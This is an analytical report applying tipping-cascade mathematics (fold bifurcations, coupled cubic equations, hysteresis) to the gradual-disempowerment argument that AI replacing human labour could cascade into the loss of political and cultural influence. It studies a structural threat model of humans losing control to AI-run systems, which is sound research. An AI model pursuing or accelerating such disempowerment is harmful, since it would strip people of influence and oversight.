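# Tipping cascades among economic, political and cultural systems

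## What a tipping cascade is, and why it is asked about AI and society

A tipping cascade is a chain of abrupt changes in linked systems. One system passes a threshold and settles into a different state, and this change pushes a second system past its own threshold. Most of the work on tipping cascades comes from ecology and climate science, where the standard examples are shallow lakes that turn from clear to turbid and the Greenland ice sheet, whose meltwater may slow the Atlantic overturning circulation. Since 2025, people have also asked whether political rights and cultural norms would break down if a society handed much of its work to artificial intelligence and workers lost their economic importance.

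### The claim about AI

The question in its present form comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies have needed living people to hold and spread them, which has limited the damage they could do. This report uses "labour leverage" to mean the power workers have because production, taxes or armed force depend on their cooperation. AI that does the work more cheaply would erode that power. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit makes the political part of this argument by comparing a future state run on AI to today's oil states,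 which he says tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most of their citizens' taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that a loss of human influence in one of three domains (economic, political, cultural) weakens it in the others, which would allow the loss to cascade. They name channels in all six directions. Money buys advertising and media outlets, and it pays for lobbying. Governments set the rules of property and contract, and decide what schools teach and which speech is legal. Public opinion affects how people vote, what they buy and where they choose to work, so a stigma against an industry can make it hard for that industry to hire talented people.

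Kulveit and colleagues argue that these channels, usually thought of as checks and balances, can make things worse because they carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry's campaign, for example, worked on both state policy and cultural attitudes. The researchers also argue that a rescue can backfire by moving the problem from the economy into politics. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy food again, but they now depend on the state for money, whereas the state used to depend on their taxes. This weakens the old exchange of taxes for representation.

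The paper makes this case through argument and historical examples. It has no equations for the links between domains, no estimates of their strength, and no probability that a loss in one domain will cause a loss in another. It says the effects "may be mutually reinforcing" and lists the location of "key thresholds or tipping points" as an open research question. The scenario doesn't strictly need thresholds. Human influence could decline a little each year in all three domains, with each loss making the next slightly easier, and the end point would be just as bad. The claim that the process contains tipping points is a further hypothesis that needs its own support.

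### Stable states, tipping points and hysteresis

A light switch illustrates most of the theory. If you press it gently, it moves a little and springs back when you let go. If you press hard enough, it snaps over and stays there until you push it back from the other side.

Each position of the switch is a stable state, which the system returns to after a small disturbance. The finger's pressure is the control parameter, usually written *c*. It changes slowly, and as it rises it can bring the system to its tipping point, the value of *c* at which the system leaves its current stable state and moves to another. Hysteresis means that the pressure must fall further to undo the change than it rose to cause it.

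The standard picture is a ball resting in one of two valleys with a ridge between them. Raising *c* tilts the landscape, and the ball's valley grows shallower as its floor and the ridge approach each other. At a critical tilt they meet and the valley disappears, which mathematicians call a fold bifurcation (or saddle-node bifurcation). The ball then rolls into the second valley. If the landscape tilts back, the ball is still in the second valley when the first reappears.

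Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?*, use the simplest equation with this behaviour. For a single system without links it reads

dx/dt = −x³ + x + c

where *x* is the system's state. The middle term is a reinforcing feedback, which drives the system further in whichever direction it already leans, and the cubic term stops it from running off to infinity. With *c* = 0 the system can rest at *x* = −1 or at *x* = +1, and *x* = 0 is the ridge.

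The system is at rest when the right-hand side is zero, which gives *c* = x³ − x. As *c* rises from zero, the lower resting point moves up from −1 until it reaches −1/√3, about −0.58, where x³ − x has a local maximum of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. For any larger *c* there is no lower resting point, and the system moves up to a state near *x* = 1.15. If the pressure then drops back to zero, the system settles at +1 and stays there. To return it to the lower state, *c* has to fall below −0.385, a reversal of 0.77 compared with the rise of 0.385 that tipped it. Between the two critical values both states exist, and which one the system occupies depends on its history.

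Some definitions of a tipping point require less. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, start from a generic definition in which a small change in parameters can change the system significantly, and note that many definitions add abruptness and irreversibility. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, reproduce a formal definition from climate science in which a tiny step past a critical value of the control parameter changes the system by at least a set amount within a set time. A threshold can meet this definition even if the system has no second stable state. Non-mathematical usage is looser still. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a tipping point at which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions. This means that one option has overtaken another, but it leaves open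 whether anything would stop people from switching back.

A fold is only one way for a system to tip. Hastings and colleagues describe systems that leave a stable state because the pressure on them changes too fast for them to follow, because random fluctuations push them out, or because of a single large shock. A society could plausibly tip in any of these ways (a war or a financial crash would be a shock), so failing to find slowly mounting pressure would not rule out tipping.

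### What can look like a cascade

Suppose that within ten years wages collapse in a country, then elections there stop changing anything, and then most people come to regard both as normal. At least four different processes could have produced this sequence, which a newspaper would probably call a domino effect.

In a causal cascade, the economic change tipped the political system. If wages had not fallen and everything else had happened as it did, the political system would have stayed in its old state.

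A common driver is an outside pressure that acts on several systems at once. It can make unlinked systems tip one after another, which looks like a cascade. For example, suppose two unlinked copies of the equation above start at *c* = 0.10 and *c* = 0, and an outside pressure raises both values equally. The first system tips once the pressure has added 0.285, and the second tips once it has added 0.385. Protecting the first system would not have stopped the second from tipping.

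Smooth mutual influence involves no tipping. If the reinforcing feedback in each system is too weak to sustain a second state (in the equation, if the middle term has a negative sign), each value of *c* has only one resting point, and the systems change smoothly together as the pressure rises and return as it falls. A steep but smooth change can look abrupt in yearly data.

Coincidence is another possible explanation, since each domain may have been close to its own threshold for separate reasons. Chance is hard to rule out with only one society to observe and one run of its history.

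A common driver is especially plausible here because AI is an obvious candidate for one. Kulveit and colleagues make one common-driver argument for correlated decline when they say that the incentive to replace people applies to firms, governments and audiences independently. Their points about lobbying and about rescues that backfire concern real links between domains. Both kinds of argument support the paper's conclusion, but they call for different remedies. Keeping wages up also protects elections if decline spreads through the links, whereas each domain needs its own defence if the shared incentive causes the decline. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) blurs the same distinction. Its section on a "Cross-System Disempowerment Cascade" describes mechanisms that operate synchronously across economy, politics and culture, with human agency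 decaying in all three at the same time. It does describe influence between the domains, through campaign money, regulation and cultural narratives, but a common driver would also produce simultaneous decay.

Klose and colleagues reviewed how climate scientists use "tipping cascade" and found that they also disagree about whether one event has to cause the next. Lenton and colleagues, and Brummitt and colleagues, reserved the term for cases where one system's tipping causes another's. Dekker and colleagues used "cascading tipping" for a sequence of abrupt transitions that need not be causal, and Rocha and colleagues counted any effect of one ecological shift on the occurrence of another. Klose and colleagues therefore distinguished three patterns (domino, two-phase and joint cascades) by how the second transition follows the first. They also caution that elements of more complex systems may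 share drivers, making it impossible to increase the pressure on only one element. From here on, "cascade" without a qualifier means that one system's tipping causes another's.

### What the model would require of a society

The mathematics applies to an economy, a political system and a culture only if each has at least two states that sustain themselves under the same outside conditions. Such states usually come from reinforcing feedback, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a candidate feedback in each domain. In the economy, people who expect automation stop investing in skills, which makes automation more attractive. In politics, a government that depends on its citizens' work has more reason to educate and heed them than one that does not. In culture, once AI systems carry much of the conversation, people give up more by avoiding them. These feedbacks are plausible, and the political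 one has a large historical literature behind it, but reinforcing feedback may still be too weak to support two states.

*Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (2026) models a corrupt state that sustains itself, because corruption feeds the network of relationships that protects it and the network feeds corruption in turn. A cascade model needs such a state, but it also needs a good state that sustains itself under the same conditions. The paper treats its clean state as an idealised reference point, not as a realistic description of any political system.

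Omelchenko (2026), in *Threshold Dynamics of Voter Radicalization on the Probability Simplex*, is the more awkward case for anyone who infers irreversibility from thresholds. His baseline model divides voters into left-radical, centrist and right-radical groups, and he proves that it cannot produce multiple long-run outcomes or an irreversible decline of the centre. He then adds a group of disengaged voters. When structural pressure is below a critical value, the centrist state wins from any starting point; above that value, any small radical presence grows until the electorate settles into a single radicalised state. Crossing the threshold therefore matters a great deal, but there is no hysteresis, since the centre recovers if the pressure drops back below it. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) departs from the picture of two stable states in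 another way. In its model, state and society stay in balance through continuous adjustment, without strong forces pulling them back to a resting point. All three are models, and none of them settles what real political systems are like. They do show that reasonable models of political dynamics can have one stable state, two, or only a weak pull towards any state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to this approach on sociological grounds. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk and none that hinders it, so their society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise, and that the resulting conflict would change the path. This criticism is slightly overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider regulation and redistribution and give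 reasons why these might fail. But it matters for modelling, because organised resistance that grows as conditions worsen acts as a restoring force, and enough of it would deepen the valley a society is in or remove the other valley. Even with resistance, Jedlička expects futures that branch, reverse or jump, which fits a landscape with several valleys at least as well as a landscape with one.

The other requirement is that the links be strong compared with the systems' margins. A margin is the distance between a system's present pressure and its threshold. In the equation above, a political system at *c* = 0.30 has a margin of 0.085. If an economic collapse adds 0.05 to the pressure on it, its margin shrinks to 0.035 but it does not tip. If the collapse adds 0.10, it tips. The same link can tip a system with a narrow margin but not one with a wide margin, so even a complete list of channels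 between domains cannot show that a cascade is likely.

Nobody has these numbers for a society, and nobody has yet measured how strongly economy, politics and culture are coupled. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of GDP and the complexity of legislation, but concede that many of the systems in question have no outside reference point to measure against. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that counts of AI use do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them, and that programmers need not have lost control of anything important in a world where AI writes all the code. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real-world use of language models for situational disempowerment, such as a user coming away with a distorted picture of reality, and treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural. Climate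 modellers have better estimates, but Fang and colleagues report that most network models of climate tipping still take their thresholds and coupling strengths largely from expert judgement.

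## How one system's tipping moves another's threshold

A link affects the receiving system only by adding pressure, so modellers can write it as an extra term in the single-system equation, dx/dt = x − x³ + c, and work out how far it moves the threshold. This is still the usual method. Fang and colleagues describe a network model of climate tipping built this way, and *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) applies the same equation to six parts of the climate system.

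### The coupled equation

A system on its own tips when c passes 0.385, by which point its lower resting point has risen to −1/√3, or −0.577.

The equation also determines where the system lands after it tips. The three solutions of x³ − x = c add up to zero. At the threshold, two of them (the lower resting point and the ridge) meet at −0.577, so the third is 2/√3, or 1.155. A system that tips under slowly rising pressure therefore jumps from −0.577 to 1.155.

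Now let an upstream system with state x₁ act on a downstream system with state x₂. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, add a linear term for each link. With a single link the downstream equation is

dx₂/dt = x₂ − x₂³ + c₂ + (d/2)(x₁ + 1)

The added term is zero when the upstream system is at −1 and d when it is at +1. The coupling strength d is therefore the pressure that the upstream system adds when it tips completely, and a positive d makes the link destabilising.

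The equation treats c₂ and the added term alike, so the downstream system tips when their sum passes 0.385. Moving the added term to the other side gives the condition

c₂ > 0.385 − (d/2)(x₁ + 1)

The right-hand side is the effective threshold. It falls as x₁ rises, and it falls abruptly when x₁ jumps.

*Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues, 2019) derives the critical coupling strength, above which a link will tip a downstream system that is under no pressure of its own. In the equation above, this strength is about 0.357, because an upstream system that has just tipped adds (d/2)(2.155) to the pressure on the downstream system, which tips when the pressure exceeds 0.385. If the downstream system is already under some pressure, the coupling strength must exceed about 93% of the gap between that pressure and 0.385.

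### A worked example: labour leverage and political institutions

Suppose x₁ represents labour leverage, which workers have near −1 and have lost near +1. The pressure c₁ could come from machines that do the same work for less. Suppose also that x₂ represents political institutions, which answer to citizens near −1 and no longer do near +1. The pressure c₂ on these institutions comes from everything except the loss of labour leverage. Influence runs only from the economy to politics, with d = 0.2.

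These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured c₁, c₂ or d for any society. With a value of 0.2, the complete loss of leverage is equivalent to about half the pressure needed to tip an otherwise untroubled political system, which is a moderate influence.

With no economic pressure, x₁ is at −1 and the political threshold is 0.385. At c₁ = 0.2, more than halfway to the economic tipping point, the threshold is still about 0.373. Just before the economy tips, x₁ has risen to −0.577 and the threshold has fallen to 0.385 − 0.1 × 0.423, or 0.343. Then x₁ jumps to 1.155 and the threshold drops to 0.385 − 0.1 × 2.155, or 0.169. This jump accounts for four-fifths of the threshold's total fall.

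What happens next depends on how much pressure the political system was already under.

If political pressure is 0.10, the institutions survive the economy's tipping, but their margin shrinks from 0.243 to 0.069. More economic pressure after that does little, because x₁ rises slowly once it is in its upper state. Economic pressure would have to reach about 4.5, more than eleven times the level that tipped the economy, to tip the institutions. But a war or constitutional crisis that added 0.07 to political pressure would now tip them, whereas just before the economy tipped it would have had to add more than 0.24.

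At 0.16 the institutions also survive the jump, but by a margin of less than 0.01. If economic pressure keeps rising, x₁ continues to rise slowly, and the political threshold reaches 0.16 when x₁ = 1.249. This happens when c₁ is about 0.70, so economic pressure has to rise by about another 80% to close that margin.

At 0.25, the economic jump tips politics at once, without any further rise in c₁ or c₂. It raises the combined pressure on the institutions from 0.292 to 0.465, well past the threshold of 0.385.

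At 0.35, politics tips first. As labour leverage erodes, the political threshold falls to 0.35 at c₁ ≈ 0.375, just before the economy tips at 0.385. Politics has no influence on the economy in this example, but a historian who dated the two events might well conclude from their order that the political breakdown caused the economic one.

These outcomes are sensitive to the coupling strength d. If d were 0.1, the institutions at 0.25 would survive the economic jump. If it were 0.4, even institutions under no other pressure would tip with the economy. The case at 0.16 is the most sensitive, since raising d from 0.20 to 0.21 is enough to make politics tip immediately. Without a measured d, a model can show that these outcomes are possible, but not which of them a given society should expect.

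### Two-phase, domino and joint cascades

The three patterns Klose and colleagues distinguished in their 2021 paper come from nearly the same experiment. They held c₂ constant at one level after another, and each time raised c₁ slowly enough for the upstream system to stay near its resting point as that point moved. Their pair is coupled both ways, so the second system's tipping also adds pressure to the first. The one-way example omits this feedback, which affects only the last of the three patterns.

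In a two-phase cascade, the upstream system tips and the pair settles into an intermediate state in which the second system has not tipped. The second tips only if the pressure on the first keeps rising. The cascade is two-phase at 0.16 and, strictly, also at 0.10, although there the second phase is so remote that it may never come. Klose and colleagues suggest a possible example from the boundary between the Eocene and Oligocene epochs. As carbon dioxide slowly declined, the Atlantic overturning circulation may have shifted first and the Antarctic ice sheet second.

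In a domino cascade, the intermediate state no longer exists, so the first tipping is enough to cause the second. This is the case at 0.25, so holding economic pressure at 0.5 would not save those institutions, although it would save the ones at 0.16.

A domino cascade can be slow. Klose and colleagues point out that the second system's vanished resting point leaves a "ghost", meaning that the system still slows down as it passes the place where the resting point used to be. This delay grows without limit as c₂ approaches 0.169 from above. Institutions that seem to have survived an economic collapse may therefore be in a new stable state, or they may still be tipping slowly, and it could be very hard to tell which from the outside.

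A joint cascade occurs when c₂ is higher still. The two systems leave their lower states together, and an observer can't tell which went first. The case at 0.35 is the nearest one-way counterpart, but there politics tips at c₁ ≈ 0.375 and the economy doesn't tip until c₁ reaches 0.385. If politics also acted on the economy with the same strength, the economy would tip with it.

The case at 0.35 is also hard to fit to the causal definition of a cascade. The erosion of labour leverage causes the political tipping, since politics would have held without it, but labour leverage hasn't yet tipped, so its tipping can't be the cause. In the two-phase case, the economic tipping is a necessary but not sufficient cause, because x₁ can reach 1.249 only from its upper state. For people worried about a slow decline, the case at 0.35 may be the most relevant of the four, because it requires only one of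 the two systems to have passed its threshold when political rights fail.

In *Coupled catastrophes*, Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014) had earlier calculated the range of downstream pressures for which both systems tip together, which they call the synchronizing window. In the example it runs from 0.169 to 0.343. Its width is the coupling coefficient times the length of the jump, 0.1 × 1.732, so it grows in proportion to the strength of the link. They illustrate it with two economies in recession, where a boom in one increases its imports from the other. The window then shows how close the second economy must be to recovery for the boom to pull it out of recession.

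Brummitt and colleagues also found that a sequence of tippings can skip a system. Suppose the political institutions influence a culture, again with d = 0.2, and the economy has no direct influence on the culture. With political pressure at 0.10, the institutions don't tip when the economy does, but their state shifts from −0.919 to −0.767. This lowers the cultural threshold from 0.377 to 0.362, so a culture under a pressure of 0.37 would tip even though the institutions had not. This happens only in a narrow range of pressures, less than a tenth as wide as the synchronizing window, but it means that two systems can be connected even when the system between them hasn't tipped.

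### Facilitated tipping, impeded tipping and back-tipping

Klose, Karle and colleagues (2020) give three rules for a one-way pair in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*. They write the coupling term as d·x₁, without the factor of ½ or the added 1, so the effective threshold becomes 0.385 − d·x₁. Since x₁ is negative before tipping and positive afterwards, the link acts in both states.

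When d is positive, a tipped upstream system lowers the downstream threshold below 0.385, which is called facilitated tipping. An untipped upstream system raises the threshold above 0.385, which is called impeded tipping. In the impeded case, the stronger the link, the more pressure the downstream system can withstand before tipping.

In back-tipping, a system that has tipped returns to its earlier state. Suppose the downstream system has tipped but the upstream system hasn't. On its own, the downstream system would return only if c₂ fell below −0.385, but its link to the untipped upstream system raises this threshold by d times the size of x₁. With x₁ = −1 and d = 0.1, the threshold is −0.285, so a smaller reversal is enough. If d is larger than 0.385, the downstream system returns even when c₂ is zero or slightly positive. For example, a government that had stopped answering to its citizens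 would start answering to them again if workers still had strong leverage, unless other pressures prevented it.

The same algebra applies when leverage has also been lost. In the worked example with the (x₁ + 1) term, if both systems have tipped and economic pressure then falls to zero, labour leverage stays lost at x₁ = 1 because of hysteresis. This loss continues to add 0.2 to the pressure on politics, so institutions recover only if c₂ falls below −0.585, rather than the −0.385 that would be enough if leverage were restored. A reform effort that would rescue an isolated political system can therefore fail because the system upstream of it hasn't recovered.

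A negative d swaps the first two rules. Losing leverage then raises the political threshold and so has a stabilising effect, as might happen if people who lost their economic power organised to defend their votes. Under the d·x₁ form, however, the same link makes politics easier to tip while workers keep their leverage, and it makes a return harder.

### Does intact leverage protect, or merely do no harm?

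The table below gives the political threshold under each of the two ways of writing the link. Both use a coefficient of 0.1, so a given change in x₁ has the same effect in each.

| Labour leverage | x₁ | Threshold with 0.1(x₁ + 1) | Threshold with 0.1x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link to politics | any | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Secure | −1 | 0.385 | 0.485 |
| About to tip | −0.577 | 0.343 | 0.443 |
| Just lost | 1.155 | 0.169 | 0.269 |

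In the first version, secure leverage leaves politics as stable as it would be with no link to the economy. The economy affects politics only when things go wrong there. In the second version, secure leverage helps politics withstand pressures that would tip it without the link.

Modellers have used both forms, sometimes in one paper. In *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping*, Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020) introduce the linear coupling as proportional to x₁ but use (x₁ + 1) in the equation they simulate. Krönke and colleagues make the link nearly neutral by shifting the scale so that an untipped system under no pressure sits at 0 and a tipped one at 1. An untipped neighbour under no pressure then adds nothing. The neutral version is natural for an ice sheet because the present climate is the baseline and the modeller wants to know what melting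 would add to it.

The two versions are mathematically the same equation. The term 0.1(x₁ + 1) equals 0.1x₁ plus a constant 0.1, so counting that constant as part of the political pressure converts one version into the other. All four cases in the worked example have the same outcomes in the protective version if c₂ is 0.20, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.45. The versions differ only in what they imply would happen without the link.

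The argument about AI and political rights depends on one system protecting another from tipping. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have kept serving people "only because of the necessity of human participation". Read literally, this means that the political system is under a pressure above 0.385 and would already have tipped without labour leverage. The neutral version can't represent this protection, because in it a political system that stands while leverage is secure would also stand with no link between the two.

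Under the literal claim, with c₂ above 0.385, the loss of labour leverage tips politics however weak the link is, because any positive d puts the new threshold below 0.385. It then doesn't matter that nobody has a number for the link's strength. A milder claim, that leverage is one of many things that protect rights, along with courts and habits, allows c₂ to be below 0.385. Whether politics tips then depends on d, as it did in the worked example. The stronger result depends mostly on the word "only", which is the part of the claim that needs the most evidence.

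Making the state independent of the labour market could also be prudent or disastrous, depending on which version is closer to the truth. Suppose political pressure is 0.42 in the protective version, and a government finds a source of revenue that frees it from relying on workers' taxes while workers keep all their bargaining power with employers. This cuts the link between labour and politics, so the political threshold drops from 0.485 to 0.385, below the pressure, and politics tips even though labour leverage has not. In the neutral version, cutting the link does no harm while leverage is secure and avoids trouble later.

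A good test of the two versions would compare a country where labour leverage is declining with states that never depended much on their citizens' work. If the protective version is right, political rights should be harder to sustain in those states under the same pressures, even before anyone there has lost leverage. Studying only the first country wouldn't distinguish the versions, because both predict the same fall in its political threshold.

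Neither version is obviously right about resistance. A backlash that starts only when people lose their leverage fits the neutral version with a negative d. The protective version with a negative d would also imply that powerful workers had been destabilising politics all along, which few people who expect a backlash would want to claim. A real link also need not be a straight line through either zero point. Half-eroded labour leverage raises the same problem that Klose and colleagues noted in 2020 in their model of Greenland and the Atlantic circulation, where a partly melted ice sheet still pulls the circulation away from its tipping point. They suggested that a different coupling function could correct this.

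### Would real domains follow this equation?

It is fair to object that the numbers above describe a cubic polynomial, not an economy. The equation comes from catastrophe theory, which was fashionable in the 1970s, and Klose and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the theory's extensive use drew criticism. Among the critiques they cite is a 1978 one by Sussmann and Zahler of its applications in the social and biological sciences.

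The usual reply is that the equation is a normal form, meaning the simplest representative of a whole class of systems with the same critical behaviour. Measure the state from the tipping point by writing u = x + 0.577. The equation then becomes

du/dt = (c − 0.385) + √3u² − u³

When u is small, the last term is negligible, leaving a constant plus a squared term. Any system that loses a stable state through an ordinary fold obeys an equation of this form close to the fold, with its own constants in place of 0.385 and √3. So a modeller doesn't need to accept the cubic to conclude that a political system near a fold has a threshold, that added pressure brings it closer to that threshold, or that it will leave its old state slowly once past the threshold.

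This defence doesn't cover everything the worked example uses. The political threshold fell by 0.173 when the economy tipped, which is the product of how far labour leverage jumped and how strongly politics responds to a change of that size. Both depend on behaviour far from the fold. The landing point of 1.155 comes from the cubic term, which the defence discards. If labour leverage fell only as far as x₁ = 0.5, the new political threshold would be 0.235 instead of 0.169, and institutions at 0.20 would survive. The straight-line link has the same weakness, because almost any smooth influence is roughly linear over a small change, but the change here is large. The return thresholds in the back-tipping rules also depend on the far side of the curve.

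Climate modellers have evidence for the equation beyond the general argument. Wunderling and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that it is a strong simplification, but they support it with records of past climates and with more detailed ocean and ice-sheet models that show similar hysteresis. They present their results as hypotheses to examine with better models.

For politics, the support is mostly theoretical. Brummitt and colleagues show that Timur Kuran's model of revolutions has the same S-shaped set of resting points. In Kuran's model, people weigh the damage to their reputation from publicly backing the opposition against the discomfort of hiding what they think, so a small shift in private opinion or in either of these pressures can bring large crowds onto the streets. An economic downturn can set this off. The model gives a real mechanism for a fold and links it to the economy,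 but it describes the tipping of support for the existing government. Hardship makes that government easier to overthrow, and whether its overthrow destroys political rights or wins them depends on who was in power. Brummitt and colleagues also note that some models of protest have no fold, and they call their own equation "two steps removed from reality" because it abstracts from models that are themselves abstractions.

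They tested it on data from the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in December 2010. They used national attributes to estimate how close each country was to its tipping point, and Facebook friendships between countries to indicate coupling. Among 16 countries, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with protests starting about three days earlier (p = 0.06), and unemployment accounted for a quarter of the variation in start dates. Food prices and internet use predicted very little. With so few countries, this is weak evidence that economic stress brings a country closer to its threshold, and it doesn't give a value for c or d. The coupling was also between countries, each with its own protests, rather than from an economy to a political system.

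The equation can therefore support the claim that a political system close enough to a fold will tip if the loss of labour leverage adds any pressure at all. But we can't use the mathematics of folds to work out how close real political systems are to a fold or how much pressure that loss would add, because both depend on the particular society.

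## Feedback, opposing links and systems of different speed

In the worked example, the loss of labour leverage put pressure on political institutions, but the breakdown of those institutions had no effect on labour. This is unlikely in a real country, where a government that no longer answers to its citizens can outlaw strikes or stop enforcing wage laws. The example also left out how fast each system reacts.

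### A return link deepens lock-in

Suppose politics now acts on the economy as strongly as the economy acts on politics. The economic equation gains the term 0.1(x₂ + 1), and political pressure stays at 0.25.

This changes little as c₁ rises. Strained but intact institutions are at x₂ ≈ −0.80 and add 0.02 to the pressure on the economy, so the economy tips at c₁ ≈ 0.364 instead of 0.385. Politics then tips without additional pressure, as before.

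Recovery requires a much larger change in pressure. Once both systems have tipped, x₂ is about 1.16 and the broken institutions add 0.216 to economic pressure. The economy recovers only when total pressure falls below −0.385, so c₁ has to fall to about −0.60. The gap between the pressure that tips the economy and the pressure that restores it grows from 0.77 to 0.965.

A negative c₁ means that something favours human labour, such as a large subsidy for hiring people. A programme that lowered c₁ to −0.5 would restore labour leverage in an economy without the return link, but it would fail here. Its critics could easily conclude that such programmes don't work, when the obstacle was political.

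Even after a successful economic rescue, hysteresis keeps the political institutions in their tipped state until c₂ falls to about −0.39, although lost leverage no longer puts pressure on them. Until then they add about 0.21 to economic pressure, so the economy would tip again at c₁ ≈ 0.17, less than half the level that tipped it the first time. If reformers lowered both pressures together, both systems would recover at about −0.54. Economic pressure would then not have to fall as far as the −0.60 needed to rescue the economy alone, but political pressure would have to fall further than −0.39.

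All these figures assume two links of equal strength. If the return link were half as strong, the economy would recover at about −0.49.

### Stabilising links can stop a cascade, or seem to favour one

Now suppose a backlash in defence of voting rights makes the link from the economy to politics stabilising, with d = −0.2. When the economy tips, the political threshold rises to 0.60 instead of falling to 0.169, so institutions at 0.25 and 0.35 both survive. Klose and colleagues (2020) mention a similar result for a chain of three systems, without showing the calculations. Two positive links let a cascade run down the chain even when the second and third systems are below their own thresholds, and a negative link prevents this.

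The outcome differs if the stabilising link runs from politics to the economy instead. The table compares the three possible return links, with political pressure at 0.25 and the original destabilising link from the economy to politics.

| Return link from politics to the economy | Economy tips at c₁ | Economy recovers at c₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | −0.385 |
| Destabilising, d = 0.2 | 0.364 | −0.601 |
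| Stabilising, d = −0.2 | 0.405 | −0.169 |

In all three cases politics tips along with the economy. The stabilising return link delays the cascade slightly and then makes the economy much easier to restore. But it can't stop the institutions from tipping, because it has almost no effect until they have tipped.

Klose and colleagues nevertheless concluded that one negative link favours a cascade when two systems affect each other. In their example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic overturning circulation (a destabilising link), and the weaker circulation cools Greenland (a stabilising link). With coefficients of 0.2 and −0.2, they found that both systems could tip while the pressure on each was below 0.385. With only the meltwater link, the pressure on Greenland would first have to reach 0.385.

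This happens because, in the d·x form, an untipped system with a negative link pushes its neighbour towards tipping. Physically, the working circulation keeps Greenland warm. If the pressure on the circulation is 0.30, the push on Greenland is about 0.18, and Greenland tips at about 0.21. The circulation then tips as well, and the resulting cooling is too weak to bring the ice back.

With the (x + 1) form, a fully intact circulation adds nothing, and a stabilising return link raises the upstream threshold slightly, as in the last row of the table. The two forms differ only in how they define Greenland's threshold "on its own". An estimate made for today's climate already includes the heat the circulation brings, and relative to that baseline the negative link doesn't favour tipping.

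The social version would require functioning institutions to erode labour leverage themselves. This is conceivable, since a state that reliably enforces property rights also protects firms that replace their workers. But evidence of a backlash after institutions fail wouldn't support this claim, because it concerns what institutions do while they function.

Strong opposing links can also prevent the pair from settling. With coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 in the d·x form and no outside pressure, the intact second system tips the first, which then tips the second. The tipped second system restores the first, the recovered first system restores the second, and the cycle repeats. Klose and colleagues found such oscillations over a wide range of pressures when the links were strong. A society in this regime would repeatedly lose and regain both labour leverage and political rights, unlike one in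 lock-in, although the two would look alike for the first half of a cycle.

### How a cascade can hop over a system

In a chain of three systems, a change in the first can tip the third without tipping the second, as in the earlier example of the economy, political institutions and culture. Brummitt and colleagues call this hopping. It can happen only if the middle system is well short of its tipping point and the other two are near theirs.

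Most older models of cascades can't produce a hop. In a sandpile or threshold model, each element has either toppled or not, so its neighbour receives the full push or none. Brummitt and colleagues point out that hopping needs elements that can affect their neighbours to at least three different degrees. They compare it to an infection that passes through someone without symptoms, so that the disease appears to jump over that person if only the visibly ill are recorded.

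The small push also limits how far a hop can reach. In the most favourable case for a hop, the economy tips and the institutions stop just short of tipping, with c₂ at 0.169. Their state moves from −0.87 to −0.58, which lowers the cultural threshold by about 0.03. Had they tipped, it would have dropped by about 0.20. A hop can therefore tip only a culture that was already close to tipping. Hops matter most where a central system is linked to many others, since some of those may be close enough to tip. Brummitt and colleagues make this point about large banks and central economies, where a modest change at the centre may be enough to tip a system at the edge.

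Their evidence from the Arab Spring is suggestive at best. They looked for triples of countries in which Facebook friendships ran from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but the third began protesting before the second. The third also couldn't have a direct Facebook link from any other country that had protested earlier. They found ten such triples, including one from Egypt through Saudi Arabia to Bahrain. This was more than in 93.3% of versions with randomised protest dates. Heavy telephone traffic between Jordan and Oman is a direct link that would explain two of the ten.

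The study also found signs of ordinary local spread. Ten of the 16 countries had a Facebook link from a country that had protested earlier, somewhat more than chance would predict (p = 0.06). The hop data can't show whether the countries in between passed on a weak influence, because nobody measured opinion in Saudi Arabia between the protests in Egypt and those in Bahrain.

Because of hopping, if political institutions survive an economic shock, that doesn't show that they kept the shock from reaching the culture.

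### Accelerating and decelerating cascades

So far all the systems have worked at the same speed, but some real systems take much longer to tip than others. In *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2026) studied an upstream system under slowly rising pressure and a downstream system that responds to it, with no return link. They measured relative speed by ε, the downstream system's timescale divided by the upstream system's. The cascade accelerates when ε is far below 1, meaning the downstream system is much faster, and decelerates when ε is far above 1.

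By one definition, a system starts to tip when the pressure on it crosses a threshold, and finishes when its state comes close to the new resting point. If the upstream system tips, seven sequences of events are possible.

| Sequence | Accelerating | Decelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Only the upstream system tips | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream starts after upstream has finished | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream starts while upstream is tipping, and finishes later | Yes | Yes |
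| Downstream starts first, and upstream starts before it has finished but ends later | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream finishes before upstream starts | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream starts and finishes while upstream is tipping | Yes | No |
| Upstream starts and finishes while downstream is tipping | No | Yes |

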